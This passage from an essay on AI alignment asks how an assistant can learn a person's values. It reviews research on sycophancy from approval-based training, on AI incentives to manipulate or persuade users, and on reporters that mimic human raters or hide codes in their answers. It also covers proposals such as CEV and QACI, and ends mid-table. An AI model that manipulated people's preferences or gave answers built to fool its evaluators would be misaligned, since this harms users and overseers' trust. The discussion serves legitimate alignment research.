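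These models were small by today's standards, and the researchers had decided in advance which users would reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how common they are or whether a real person's values would change.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have contributed along with other changes. A passage that the software developer Willison (2025) highlighted on his blog adds that the changes weakened the influence of the company's primary reward signal. The case gives some support to the concern about training on approval, but several things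 changed at once. It also shows a model telling people what they already liked to hear, which is different from changing what they want.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help reduce flattery that people soon tire of. But it may make slower kinds of influence more rewarding, because an AI that plans further ahead has more time to benefit from changing someone.

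### When the person changes too

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem mathematically. In their model, a person's state of mind, θ, can change over time and determines how they rate what happens. One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. Suppose the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them:

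total = R_θ₁ + R_θ₂ + R_θ₃ + …

where R_θₜ is his rating at step t, given his state of mind at that step. The first conspiracy video costs the AI 100 points, but it makes Bob a believer, and each later video earns 100. From the third step on, converting him has paid off.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version. Suppose a person can change in only one way and cannot change back. If the AI could get a higher average rating after the change than before it, then an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. For instance, if wearing down the old man's resistance loses the AI 60 points in complaints but raises his daily rating from 4 to 10, the AI recovers the loss in ten days. Shortening the AI's horizon to less than ten days would remove this incentive but could create others. An AI that looks only one step ahead will serve Bob clickbait, because it ignores the trust it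 will lose later.

The alternative is to choose more carefully whose ratings count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options and find problems with all of them, including these:

| Whose ratings count | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI gains by making him easier to please |
| The person at the end | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The AI holds him to views he might outgrow |
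| The person as he would have become without the AI | The AI cannot help him improve on that |
| Every possible version of him must prefer the AI's plan to doing nothing | The AI may never be allowed to do anything |

Hibbard's revised proposal, in the third row, removes the direct reward for changing the person, but an AI may still do so as a side effect. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An AI that serves his original wishes will push him into that life and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

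Under the last row, the assistant could not hire the night carer, because the man opposes it in March, even though he is glad of her in September. Carroll and colleagues also define influence very broadly. An AI influences someone if the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing, so a good therapist would count. Their results describe what an ideal optimiser would do in invented cases. They show that an incentive to change people can exist, but experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect on real people.

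### How far an AI can move people

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for models that learn what each individual wants, but accepts that such a model would also learn which arguments and emotional appeals work best on that person. Over time, it could shift the person's preferences towards its own ends, which the paper calls preference laundering.

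AI systems can be persuasive even without that kind of knowledge. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people had nearly 19,000 typed conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, all on British policy, and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. After conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, people rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something neutral, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

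The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from quantity. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The study doesn't show how much a good simulator of the person would add.

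It also tested behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and one with an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. One short conversation evidently has little lasting effect on most people's opinions, and the values behind an old man's wish to stay in his own house are probably harder to change than his view of a policy. But the researchers told the AI systems to persuade, and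 they studied strangers who talked to the systems a few times at most. An assistant that someone talks to every day for years might have a much larger effect, or people might learn to ignore it.

An AI can rig an answer without changing the person's mind for long. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. If the old man's yes authorises the assistant to sell his house, it only has to last until he signs. A simple precaution would be for someone other than the assistant to ask him again some months later, before anything irreversible is done.

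## Why perfect predictions still leave values open

Now suppose that the assistant never steers the old man's answers and that its simulator is flawless. The assistant can fill in every entry in his answer function and predict everything else he does. According to the fifth step of the argument, it still would not know what he values.

### Opposite values, identical behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied an observer in this position. It knows what a person will do in every situation, so watching him longer teaches it nothing. To get from his behaviour to his values, it has to split the behaviour into two parts. One is his reward function, R, which here scores each action in each situation. The other is a planner, p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all his skill, biases and mistakes.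 The observer knows only the behaviour, π, where

p(R) = π

Many pairs of p and R give the same π. In fact, for any behaviour and any reward function at all, some planner connects the two. Take the old man's refusal of a night carer, which at least three accounts predict perfectly:

| Account of the man | Value of refusing | Value of accepting | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
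| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest value | Refuses |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest value | Refuses |
| Fixed habits | 0 | 0 | Ignores the values | Refuses |

The same method works for his whole life. The rational account assigns 1 to whatever he does in each situation and 0 to everything else, the anti-rational account assigns −1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else, and the third assigns 0 to everything. All three give the same predictions for every word he will ever say, but an assistant that believed the first would send no carer, one that believed the second would send her, and one that believed the third would have no reason to do anything for him.

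Most people would say, more sensibly, that he values his independence and his safety but underestimates his risk of falling. But the same behavior also fits an account in which he wants to be dependent and hurt, and a perverse planner makes him act as if he wanted the opposite.

A longer record of his behaviour would not help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that produce the same record but in which different actions are best. A procedure that uses only the record must behave the same way in both. If it picks the right action 70% of the time in one world, it picks the right one at most 30% of the time in the other, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time. A reliable statement of the person's preferences would distinguish the two worlds, but calling the man's statement reliable assumes something about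 how his words relate to his values. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows everything he would say, and the anti-rational man also says "I don't want a carer".

### Why the simplest account does not help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account of the man has to reproduce his behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest one that produces the behaviour alone. The programs for the three odd accounts are barely longer than that, because each adds only a brief instruction, such as "give 1 to whatever this program does".

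Suppose the program for his behaviour takes a million bits and the brief instruction takes a hundred. The sensible account must also record which parts of his behaviour are mistakes, and how large they are. If that takes another 10,000 bits, and each extra bit halves an account's odds, the sensible account is vastly less likely than the odd ones. The mirror image of the sensible account needs only two extra minus signs, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer one over the other.

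Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is longer. They point out that people's biases are detailed and hard to measure. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values would have to specify how much of each price was a mistake. Cultures also differ over what counts as rational, so the account would have to include some contested judgements. These points make the conjecture plausible but don't prove it. The mirror-image result is more secure, because it requires only a programming language in which reversing two signs is easy.

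### What ordinary psychology adds

People judge each other's values every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a roughly sensible way to get it. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few simple ones, with enough data, will suffice to infer the rest.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming that people make mistakes because their time, memory and attention are limited. An observer should then give more weight to choices people have thought about for longer. For the old man, this favours what he says after a night to think it over. It also makes the anti-rational account look absurd, since that man would have to work out carefully what was best for him in order to avoid it. The paper says only that this assumption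 may avoid the problem. The assumption seems reasonable, but designers have to make it before they interpret the data, because no behaviour could refute the anti-rational account.

Another possible assumption is that people learn to get what they want. In the discussion of Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a commenter imagines a toddler choosing between a cupcake and a cricket. The first time, the child eats the cricket and cries, which proves little. By the fiftieth time, the child reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. Under this assumption, we can infer that the child prefers cupcakes.

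*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that an observer who assumes only that a learner's average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero can find out the learner's preferred action in each situation but, in general, nothing more. To learn how the other options compare, the observer needs a stronger assumption, such as that the learner makes worse mistakes less often, according to a fixed formula. People fit that formula exactly only if they know exactly what each option is worth to them. This limitation would matter if the old man couldn't have his first choice, for instance because a hospital refused to send him home without a carer. The assistant might know that he would most like to manage alone, but not whether he would rather have the carer or move in with his daughter.

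Researchers can also work out how much a given assumption about behaviour leaves unknown about a person's values. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) does this for people who are especially impatient about the near future, who might take £50 today over £60 next month but not £50 in a year over £60 a month later. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems concern an observer that learns the reward and the model of behaviour together from a single stream of data. Designers can narrow the range of possible rewards by choosing the model of behaviour first, but they may choose a wrong one.

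An observer might also look inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want the opposite, to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. If her decision procedure uses only the cards, she wants the money. But to check this, the observer has to know which parts of her brain represent the cards, and it cannot learn that from her behaviour alone.

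Another commenter on Armstrong's post doubted that there is always a reward function to find. A pen behaves predictably, for example, but we don't think it has values. On this view, something literally has a reward function only if it predicts the consequences of its actions and picks the action whose consequences score highest. For anything else, a reward function is a mathematical convenience, like describing the solar system with the Earth at the centre. The old man weighs consequences when he thinks about the carer, but probably not when he says "I'm fine" out of habit. An account of his values may therefore fit his considered decisions much better than his passing remarks.

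### What he would say and what is true

A perfect prediction of the man's answers can also leave out ordinary facts that he doesn't know. Suppose the night carer steals small sums from a drawer. The assistant can tell from its records, but the man has not noticed. If his daughter asks the assistant whether the carer treats him well, and it gives the answer he would give, it will say "Yes".

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check. In the example in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, people watch a diamond through a camera. A model called the predictor forecasts what will happen in the room. Another model, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter might be a direct translator, which reports what the predictor's state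 implies about the diamond, or a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would conclude.

| What happens | Human rater's answer | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, camera shows the theft | No | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, camera hacked to hide the theft | Yes | Yes | No |

Designers train the reporter to match the raters' answers. If the training data contain only the first two cases, both reporters score perfectly, so training does not favour either one. If the data also include the third case, the rater marks the wrong answer as right, so training favours the human simulator. Designers can investigate some cases more carefully and correct the labels, but this works only for tricks that the investigators can uncover, and a reporter could learn to predict the investigators'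 answers instead.

Training may also produce a human simulator more easily than a direct translator. A predictor that models the whole situation, including the raters, already represents what they will answer, so the reporter only has to output that answer. A direct translator has to learn how ordinary words correspond to the predictor's internal states.

The Alignment Research Center held a contest for solutions, which drew 197 proposals. It gave prizes to 32 that overcame every counterexample it had published so far, and then described new counterexamples to the main approaches. These are three of the ideas:

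| Proposed remedy | Why it might work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | A human simulator says the same thing whether or not someone has hacked the camera | The reporter varies its answers at random, within what the video allows |
| Reward answers that help another AI | True answers carry useful information | The reporter hides a code in its answers |
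| Penalise answers that jump when the predictor's state barely changes | As a thief blocks the camera faster and faster, a human simulator suddenly switches from "gone" to "still there" | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change |

The Center acknowledges that some of these failures require pessimistic assumptions about how the models work. They show that a remedy is not guaranteed to work, but they don't show that it would fail in practice.

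Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a model's internal signals can reveal whether a claim is true even when its text is misleading. The researchers propose telling the model during training how easily its evaluator is swayed, and telling it in use that the evaluator cannot be swayed. They tested this on one-digit sums, using a reward signal that often rewarded the model for agreeing with a user's wrong answer. The model accepted 47.9% of wrong answers without these descriptions and an average of 21.6% with them, but the method worked in only six of nine runs.

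In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically biased articles. Describing the bias during training raised its rate of even-handed answers from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the model had scored 82.0% before this training. They present both experiments as small first tests. The first used one-digit sums, which people can easily check, so it does not show whether the method would work on questions people cannot check.

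A reliable direct translator would tell the daughter about the thefts, but it is less clear what it could report if she asked whether her father really wants a night carer. Whether the diamond is on the pedestal doesn't depend on what anyone says about it. Her father's real wishes may not be independent in this way, and the assistant may represent nothing about them beyond what he would say and do in various circumstances.

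### Honest answers that disagree

The old man's answers in March depend on who is in the room, although he never lies. The order of questions can also change what people report about their own values. Some of this variation is random error, as in the repeated choices between life stories, and a simulator could average it out. But if the old man reliably says yes when his daughter is there and no when she isn't, averaging only mixes two consistent answers.

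In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong starts from such contradictions. People have few of their preferences in mind at any moment, but a short prompt, such as a friend's question or an item on television, can bring others to mind. He proposes to define a person's preferences by how they would react to each possible prompt if it were the first they met in, say, a week. Keeping the prompts short and separate gives the AI little chance to change the person. A one-step hypothetical is a prompt about something new to the person, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights.

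Armstrong expects these reactions to contradict each other even more than answers to familiar questions do, but he also expects them to form an informative pattern. If the old man refused "a night carer" but accepted "someone in the spare room", he might object more to being looked after than to having company.

Someone asked whether a person might answer a new question arbitrarily and then stick to the answer to seem consistent. Armstrong replied that this doesn't matter, because nobody puts the questions to the person. A good simulator helps here because the assistant can try a thousand wordings on a simulation that has never heard any of them, while the man can hear a question for the first time only once.

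The assistant then has a thousand reactions and needs a rule for combining them. Armstrong has proposed one. Another researcher drew a more radical conclusion from his work, arguing that once designers have chosen a learning procedure and a model of the human, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. On this view, people are physical systems, and preferences appear only in some way of describing them. Armstrong replied, more mildly, that people lack consistent preferences, so the AI should look for a good approximation that covers their contradictions and uncertainties.

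If the radical view is right, the designers cannot discover that their procedure found the wrong values, only that they carried it out badly. But they can still have better or worse reasons for choosing it. The old man could reasonably complain about a procedure that counted only what he said while his daughter was in the room, even if he had no hidden preference that it missed.

### Are preferences the wrong target?

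Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences should not be the target. People construct them from reasons and values, often on the spot, so a ranking of two options leaves out why someone ranks them that way and how the ranking should extend to new cases. People may also have no ranking for some options. A person choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom may find neither better, but not find them equally good either. One sign of this is that adding a small bonus to one option doesn't settle the choice, as it would if the two were equally good. If the old man has no fixed rate of exchange between staying at home and leaving money to his daughter, a formula that weighs them at 10 and 5 specifies a trade-off he hasn't settled on.

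Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should follow standards suited to its role, which everyone affected should help to agree on. A good assistant would be unsure about a person's wishes and treat hard choices as hard. It would respect people's values, let those values change without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. They add that much current training already resembles this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than saying what they want for themselves.

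Under this proposal, the assistant would not have to decide whether the man's answer in March or September shows his real wishes. It could explain the choice, suggest a week's trial and leave the decision to him. But someone still has to find out what people consider good assistance, and those judgements will also vary with wording and time. A simulator could predict them too, but that would leave the same doubts about which ones to follow. The proposal does have a practical advantage, since many people can inspect and debate a public standard, which they cannot do with one man's shifting wishes.

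### Does every remedy just move the problem?

*The Specification Trap* would count such a standard as another fixed statement of values. Its author, Spizzirri, argues that no such statement can keep an AI reliably aligned as it becomes more capable, and that the obvious fixes only move the problem elsewhere.

One fix is to keep updating the statement. Spizzirri replies that each update has the same gaps as the last, and that the AI's own work keeps changing what people's words mean. One of his examples is consent. After years with a friendly assistant, people may trust it enough to approve things they would once have refused. New answers would record the approval without showing that anything had changed.

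This is a serious problem for consent, but it doesn't show that updating always fails. If the man's feelings about carers change over six months and the assistant asks him every month, its information will seldom be far out of date, and a mistake will mean a few bad nights. Updating helps much less if the assistant has already sold his house, because a sale is hard to undo.

Another repair is to ask for meta-preferences, which are preferences about how to settle conflicts between other preferences. The man might say, "Go by what I tell you when I'm rested and on my own." Spizzirri objects that meta-preferences can conflict too, so the designers must either stop at an arbitrary point or go on forever. But the man's rule still leaves fewer conflicts. It settles the disagreement between his answers in March, though not the one between March and September, since he is alone both times. Spizzirri's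 argument doesn't show that the remaining conflicts must be serious.

Spizzirri would prefer an AI to develop values through experience and interaction. He concedes that designers would still have to specify its training environment and the criteria for success, but says this moves the hard choices to where people can test them. His account therefore implies that moving a problem can be progress. His argument supports Armstrong and Mindermann's point that inferring values from behaviour requires a further assumption, but it gives less reason to think that every such assumption will be inadequate.

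### A man can be wrong about what he values

A person's answers can conflict even if there is a fact about what the person values, just as two thermometers can give different readings in the same room. Someone may long for years to retire to the seaside and be miserable there by the first winter. A realist about values would say that such people were wrong about what they wanted, and that the old man's values are facts about him that his answers reflect imperfectly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a modest version of this view, in which a person has true preferences but discovers them only through experience, and the AI aims to satisfy those preferences.

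A realist can accept Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because it concerns what an observer can infer from behaviour, and a fact may exist even if behaviour doesn't reveal it. Spizzirri objects to moral realism, a stronger view, on the grounds that even if objective moral facts exist, nobody knows which ones they are or how to tell whether an AI has found them. This objection counts against using realism as a method for building an AI, but not against the claim that a target exists.

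The realist also has to distinguish finding out what one values from coming to value something else. By September, the old man is glad to have his carer. He may have been wrong in March about what having her would be like, or six months of relying on her may have changed what he wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when preferences drift or adapt to circumstances, the later ones are no better informed than the earlier ones.

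The assistant could use a flawless simulator to get some evidence by simulating the man in March, letting him spend one evening with the carer and asking him again. If he changed his mind at once, he had probably misjudged her. If he changed it only after months in which he lost the habit of managing alone, he had more likely adapted to relying on her. But someone would still have to decide that an evening with the carer improves his judgement and that months of dependence do not.

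## Responses that define an idealised answer in advance

Several researchers have proposed letting the AI simulate people as accurately as it can, but specifying in its goal, before it begins to act, which of the simulated answers counts. Usually this is an idealised answer, meaning what a person would say under specified better conditions, such as more knowledge or more time to think. These proposals accept the first two steps of the argument, in which the AI fills in missing answers by prediction and has no reason to ask, but they try to block the later steps.

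### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is his request for box A, from his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

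Most questions need a longer extrapolation. Yudkowsky wants the AI to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others but in fact because he hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI leaves the plan out of Fred's volition.

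The AI would start from detailed models of everyone alive and extrapolate each of them. Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how far to trust the results:

- Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone wants a banana only while they don't have one.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

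The AI then looks for coherent wishes, ones that many people's extrapolations share and few strongly oppose. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can understand today, the AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying it. If the extrapolation is too chaotic to read, the AI should call a programmer or shut down.

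The result is meant to be a temporary plan for the world. The AI first works out what people would want to replace it with, which might be a better method of extrapolation, a legislature or no AI at all. Yudkowsky came to doubt that the rules about coherence belonged in this first stage, because a rule requiring compromise is hard to remove when removing it also requires compromise.

The proposal addresses step 5 of the argument by specifying which answer counts. It also addresses step 3 by treating a predicted objection as a reason to change course: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". But it gives the most weight to the objections of the extrapolated people. If the old man would be glad of a night carer once he knew what having one was like, his actual complaints in March might count for little.

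Yudkowsky does not think people should treat each other this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that, because people extrapolate badly and are too ready to interfere in others' lives for their own good. He thinks a powerful AI needs different precautions. If it warned Fred that his wish would kill him and then granted it because he insisted, Yudkowsky would consider that close to murder.

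### A verdict after long reflection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for defining an AI's goal by a process that would find the goal, instead of stating the goal itself. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a simple version, in which the value of a possible world w is

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection

Nobody has to do the reflecting. The AI estimates what the verdict would be and chooses actions that should score well by it.

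Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify such a goal exactly. He started with a model of a person and imagined that person in a simulated setting with enormous computing power and as much time as they want. The AI's goal is to maximise the utility function this person would eventually write down. This is meant to block both step 4 and step 5, since the AI cannot tire, bribe or flatter someone who exists only in a definition. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution, but he said that, as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

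### Replacing a question from the past

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, ties the idealised answer to a real event. First, a computer generates a very large file of random text, called the question, and shows it to a user, Cindy. She has a day to think and then sends back a file, called the answer. The rest of the AI starts running only after that, and its goal depends on what she would have sent back if she had been shown a different question.

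The real question is gibberish, and Cindy's real answer may be too. The file is useful because a gigabyte of random data is almost certainly unique, so it identifies the exact day and person the definition refers to. The AI can learn what Cindy is like from any other source, including a scan of her brain.

Write A(q) for the answer she would have sent to question q. A day is too short to work out what people value, but her answers can form a chain:

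a₁ = A("What utility function represents human values?")

a₂ = A(a₁ and a request to improve on it)

a₃ = A(a₂ and a request to improve on it)

and so on. Each simulated Cindy reads the notes left by the one before, works for a day and passes on her own. When one of them begins her answer with an agreed phrase followed by a formula, the chain stops and the AI maximises the formula. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, later wrote the scheme out in mathematics, with what they believe are most of the critical details.

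QACI mainly targets step 4, because the day in question is over before the AI can influence anyone. It leaves step 5 to the simulated Cindys, who have to decide what human values are.

All of this assumes designers can build an AI that reliably pursues whatever formula they give it, which critics of QACI consider the harder problem. The AI must also behave well before it has worked out the formula. Leake expects it to be careful because it can guess that Cindy would not want it to cause damage. One critic replied that anyone who could make an AI that careful would already have solved most of the alignment problem.

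### Combining the preferences a person already has

Armstrong's research agenda stays closer to people as they are. It starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons people make in their heads between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Each comparison has a weight that reflects how strongly the person feels. The AI collects these preferences by predicting the person's reactions to short, separate prompts, the one-step hypotheticals described in the last section. Armstrong leaves out reactions to very unusual situations, including long idealised reflection, because people can come to endorse almost anything under strange enough conditions.

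The AI groups similar preferences, extends them to new cases and adds them up by weight. It then adjusts the weights to reflect the person's meta-preferences, such as wishes about what to want. Suppose the old man's wish to stay in his house counts 5 in favour of a night carer, his dislike of fuss counts 4 against her, and his wish to leave money to his daughter counts 2 against. The total is −1, so the assistant does not hire her. But he also wishes he were less stubborn about accepting help. If that wish halves the weight of his dislike of fuss, the total becomes +1 and the assistant hires her. If it reduces the weight by only a quarter, the total is zero. Armstrong admits that the power he gives to meta-preferences is somewhat arbitrary, and hopes such choices will not matter much.

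The output is a utility function for one person at one time. The process corrects factual mistakes, so if someone wants to date a particular person only because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy, he gets help with being happy instead. It does not correct bad character, so a selfish man would get a selfish utility function.

Armstrong responds mainly to step 5. He and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone values, so he adds the assumption that the comparisons in people's heads are their preferences. He presents this as a choice designers make, not a discovery. He gave the approach a little over a 10% chance of leading to safe AI and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would help other approaches.

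### Why the AI cannot steer an answer from the past

What Cindy would have written was fixed before the AI started, so QACI's learning process is uninfluenceable. The AI also has no reason to rig its simulation of her, because its score depends on what she would really have written, not on what the simulation produces.

The drawback is that Cindy has no authority once her day is over. If she later tells the AI to stop, her words are only evidence about what she would have written that day, and an AI that already knows that can ignore them. Leake counts it as an advantage that the user's values are locked in, but that is true only if the definition was right.

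A definition can allow the person's later objections to count. If the old man's answer in March would have been "Try a carer, but send her away if I ask you to", an AI that follows that answer has to send her away if he asks in September. But the answer will include such a condition only if the designers require it or the idealised person would have thought to ask for it.

Armstrong expects trouble when the AI tells someone "this is what you really prefer", because people will almost inevitably answer "no". He mentions involving the person in building the utility function as one remedy. He also suggests that if everyone is confident the function is safe, the AI might subtly manipulate the person into accepting it. A reader asked why the person could not change the function instead, since anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less. Letting the person change the function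 is safer, because their refusal may be the only sign that it is wrong.

Yudkowsky considered having one person, the Last Judge, look at the predicted outcome before it takes effect and answer only yes or no. He was unsure whether this was wise, since even a good future may shock people today. Most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and a judge from their time might have vetoed the present. In his plan, people can stop the project at any point until the AI is set irrevocably in motion. After that, anyone may disagree with what the AI does, and he thinks nobody would be morally obliged to defer to it, but disagreement alone would not stop it.

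Christiano later changed his approach because of problems with hypothetical reflection. In his newer version, real people deliberate for as long as they need while the AI keeps them safe, and they eventually score its conduct. The AI could then tamper with their deliberation, so he adds a second set of scores. For each short period, such as an hour, someone judges what share of a person's value was lost through the way the person changed. If the losses are l₁, l₂, l₃ and so on, the AI's total is

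final score × (1 − l₁) × (1 − l₂) × (1 − l₃) × …

The final score is the product of the hourly scores, so a loss of one part in a million every hour for ten years would still leave about 92% of it. But if the AI spends a single hour replacing the person with an obedient accomplice, that hour scores zero and so does the product, while an average over the ten years would barely change. The scheme works only if the people or systems doing the hourly scoring can detect tampering as well as the AI can hide it, and Christiano considers this the core of the safety problem.

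### Who decides which conditions are better

Any list of ideal conditions is a value judgement. To make someone wiser, one adviser might send them to a website about rational thinking and another might send them to church. Even giving someone more knowledge can lead to different answers, depending on what they learn. The simulated old man may accept a night carer after studying the statistics on falls, but may refuse one after spending a week rereading his late wife's letters about the carer who stole from her. Someone has to decide what he learns, in what order and when to stop. An AI free to make those choices could pick the ones that led to an easy goal, which would bring back step 4 inside the simulation.

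Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. This doesn't trouble him as long as life under each would be good. He starts with knowledge and speed of thought because asking what definition of wisdom someone would choose if they were wiser already requires a definition of wisdom. People can instead ask what definition they would choose if they knew more and thought faster, and then use the answer to ask again. This avoids the circularity, but it doesn't make the starting point neutral.

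Designers could also keep changing the conditions until they liked the result. Yudkowsky would allow them about three tries, which gives them log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits, of influence over the future. He would not let them write in a list of rights, even though he thinks 80% of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. His position is consistent, but it leaves the 20% relying on a Last Judge to switch the AI off.

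A related objection to Armstrong's method is that many people's meta-preferences seem terrible. The critic who raised it said he would worry less if the method were used on a philosopher such as William MacAskill. If there are moral truths, people who reason badly about morality might never reach them, and the method would lock in their mistakes. The critic would prefer to first find out how philosophical reasoning works, or to coordinate globally so that nobody has to settle on values in a hurry.

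Armstrong replied that he would give such people's ordinary preferences more weight than their meta-preferences, and that he was working on how to handle meta-preferences that are confident but ignorant. He also said he was aiming for an adequate result because he doubts that an optimal one exists. Giving ordinary preferences more weight helps if a person has one foolish rule about what they ought to want. But someone then has to judge which rules are foolish, and the point of using the person's own meta-preferences was to leave such judgements to them.

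The critic also doubted that machine learning could extend people's preferences to new cases. Someone may value the existence of happy conscious beings without being able to tell which physical systems are conscious. Armstrong agreed that standard methods cannot yet settle such questions, though he sees them as a problem of working out what people's concepts refer to.

### How long reflection can go wrong

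Armstrong warns that if people reflect for very long periods, their values may drift at random until they happen to settle, in which case the final answer may depend more on chance than on insight.

Ordinary accidents can also break QACI's chains. One simulated Cindy might go for a walk and be hit by a lorry, or drop her cup on the keyboard and type something that the AI reads as a formula. If each day has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong in a way that later Cindys cannot repair, a chain of 30,000 days (about 82 years) has about a 95% chance of including at least one such day.

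The proposed remedy is to run a thousand slightly different copies of each day and combine their answers. If accidents are independent, even three copies and a majority vote would cut the risk over the whole chain to about 0.1%. But the copies are all the same woman with nearly the same notes, so a bad idea that persuades one will probably persuade most of them. Leake's only answer was that such a failure seemed unlikely enough for the plan to remain promising.

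Someone in one of the simulations could also build a dangerous AI that realises it is in a simulation and writes its own goal into the answer file. Leake accepted that this was possible and that extra copies of Cindy probably wouldn't stop it.

### Whether the simulated people are people

If an AI simulates Cindy in enough detail, the simulation may be conscious. Over a chain of 30,000 days, the AI would then create 30,000 people, or 30 million with a thousand copies of each day, and switch each of them off at the end of the day. Supporters of QACI have suggested storing them and giving them good lives later. Leake also argued that an AI with the right goal would care about the people inside its computations. But it would have to suspect that they were people before it ran the simulations it uses to work out what to care about.

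Yudkowsky hoped to avoid the problem by predicting only general features of the result. Without simulating any individual in full, an AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated humanity would agree on some proposal. That could be enough for urgent decisions about humanity as a whole, but it would be less useful to the old man's assistant, which has to predict one person. Yudkowsky also saw that a ban on conscious simulations could bias the results, particularly on the question of which simulations are conscious.

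### Forecasting what people will come to value

An easier way to estimate considered values is to forecast how opinions will change. *Simulating Values*, a chapter of a self-published online book, reports an experiment with GPT-4o. The researcher chose 17 questions from the General Social Survey, on subjects such as marijuana, religion and the roles of men and women. The researcher then gave the model the results up to 2021 and asked it to predict those for 2024.

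| Method | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
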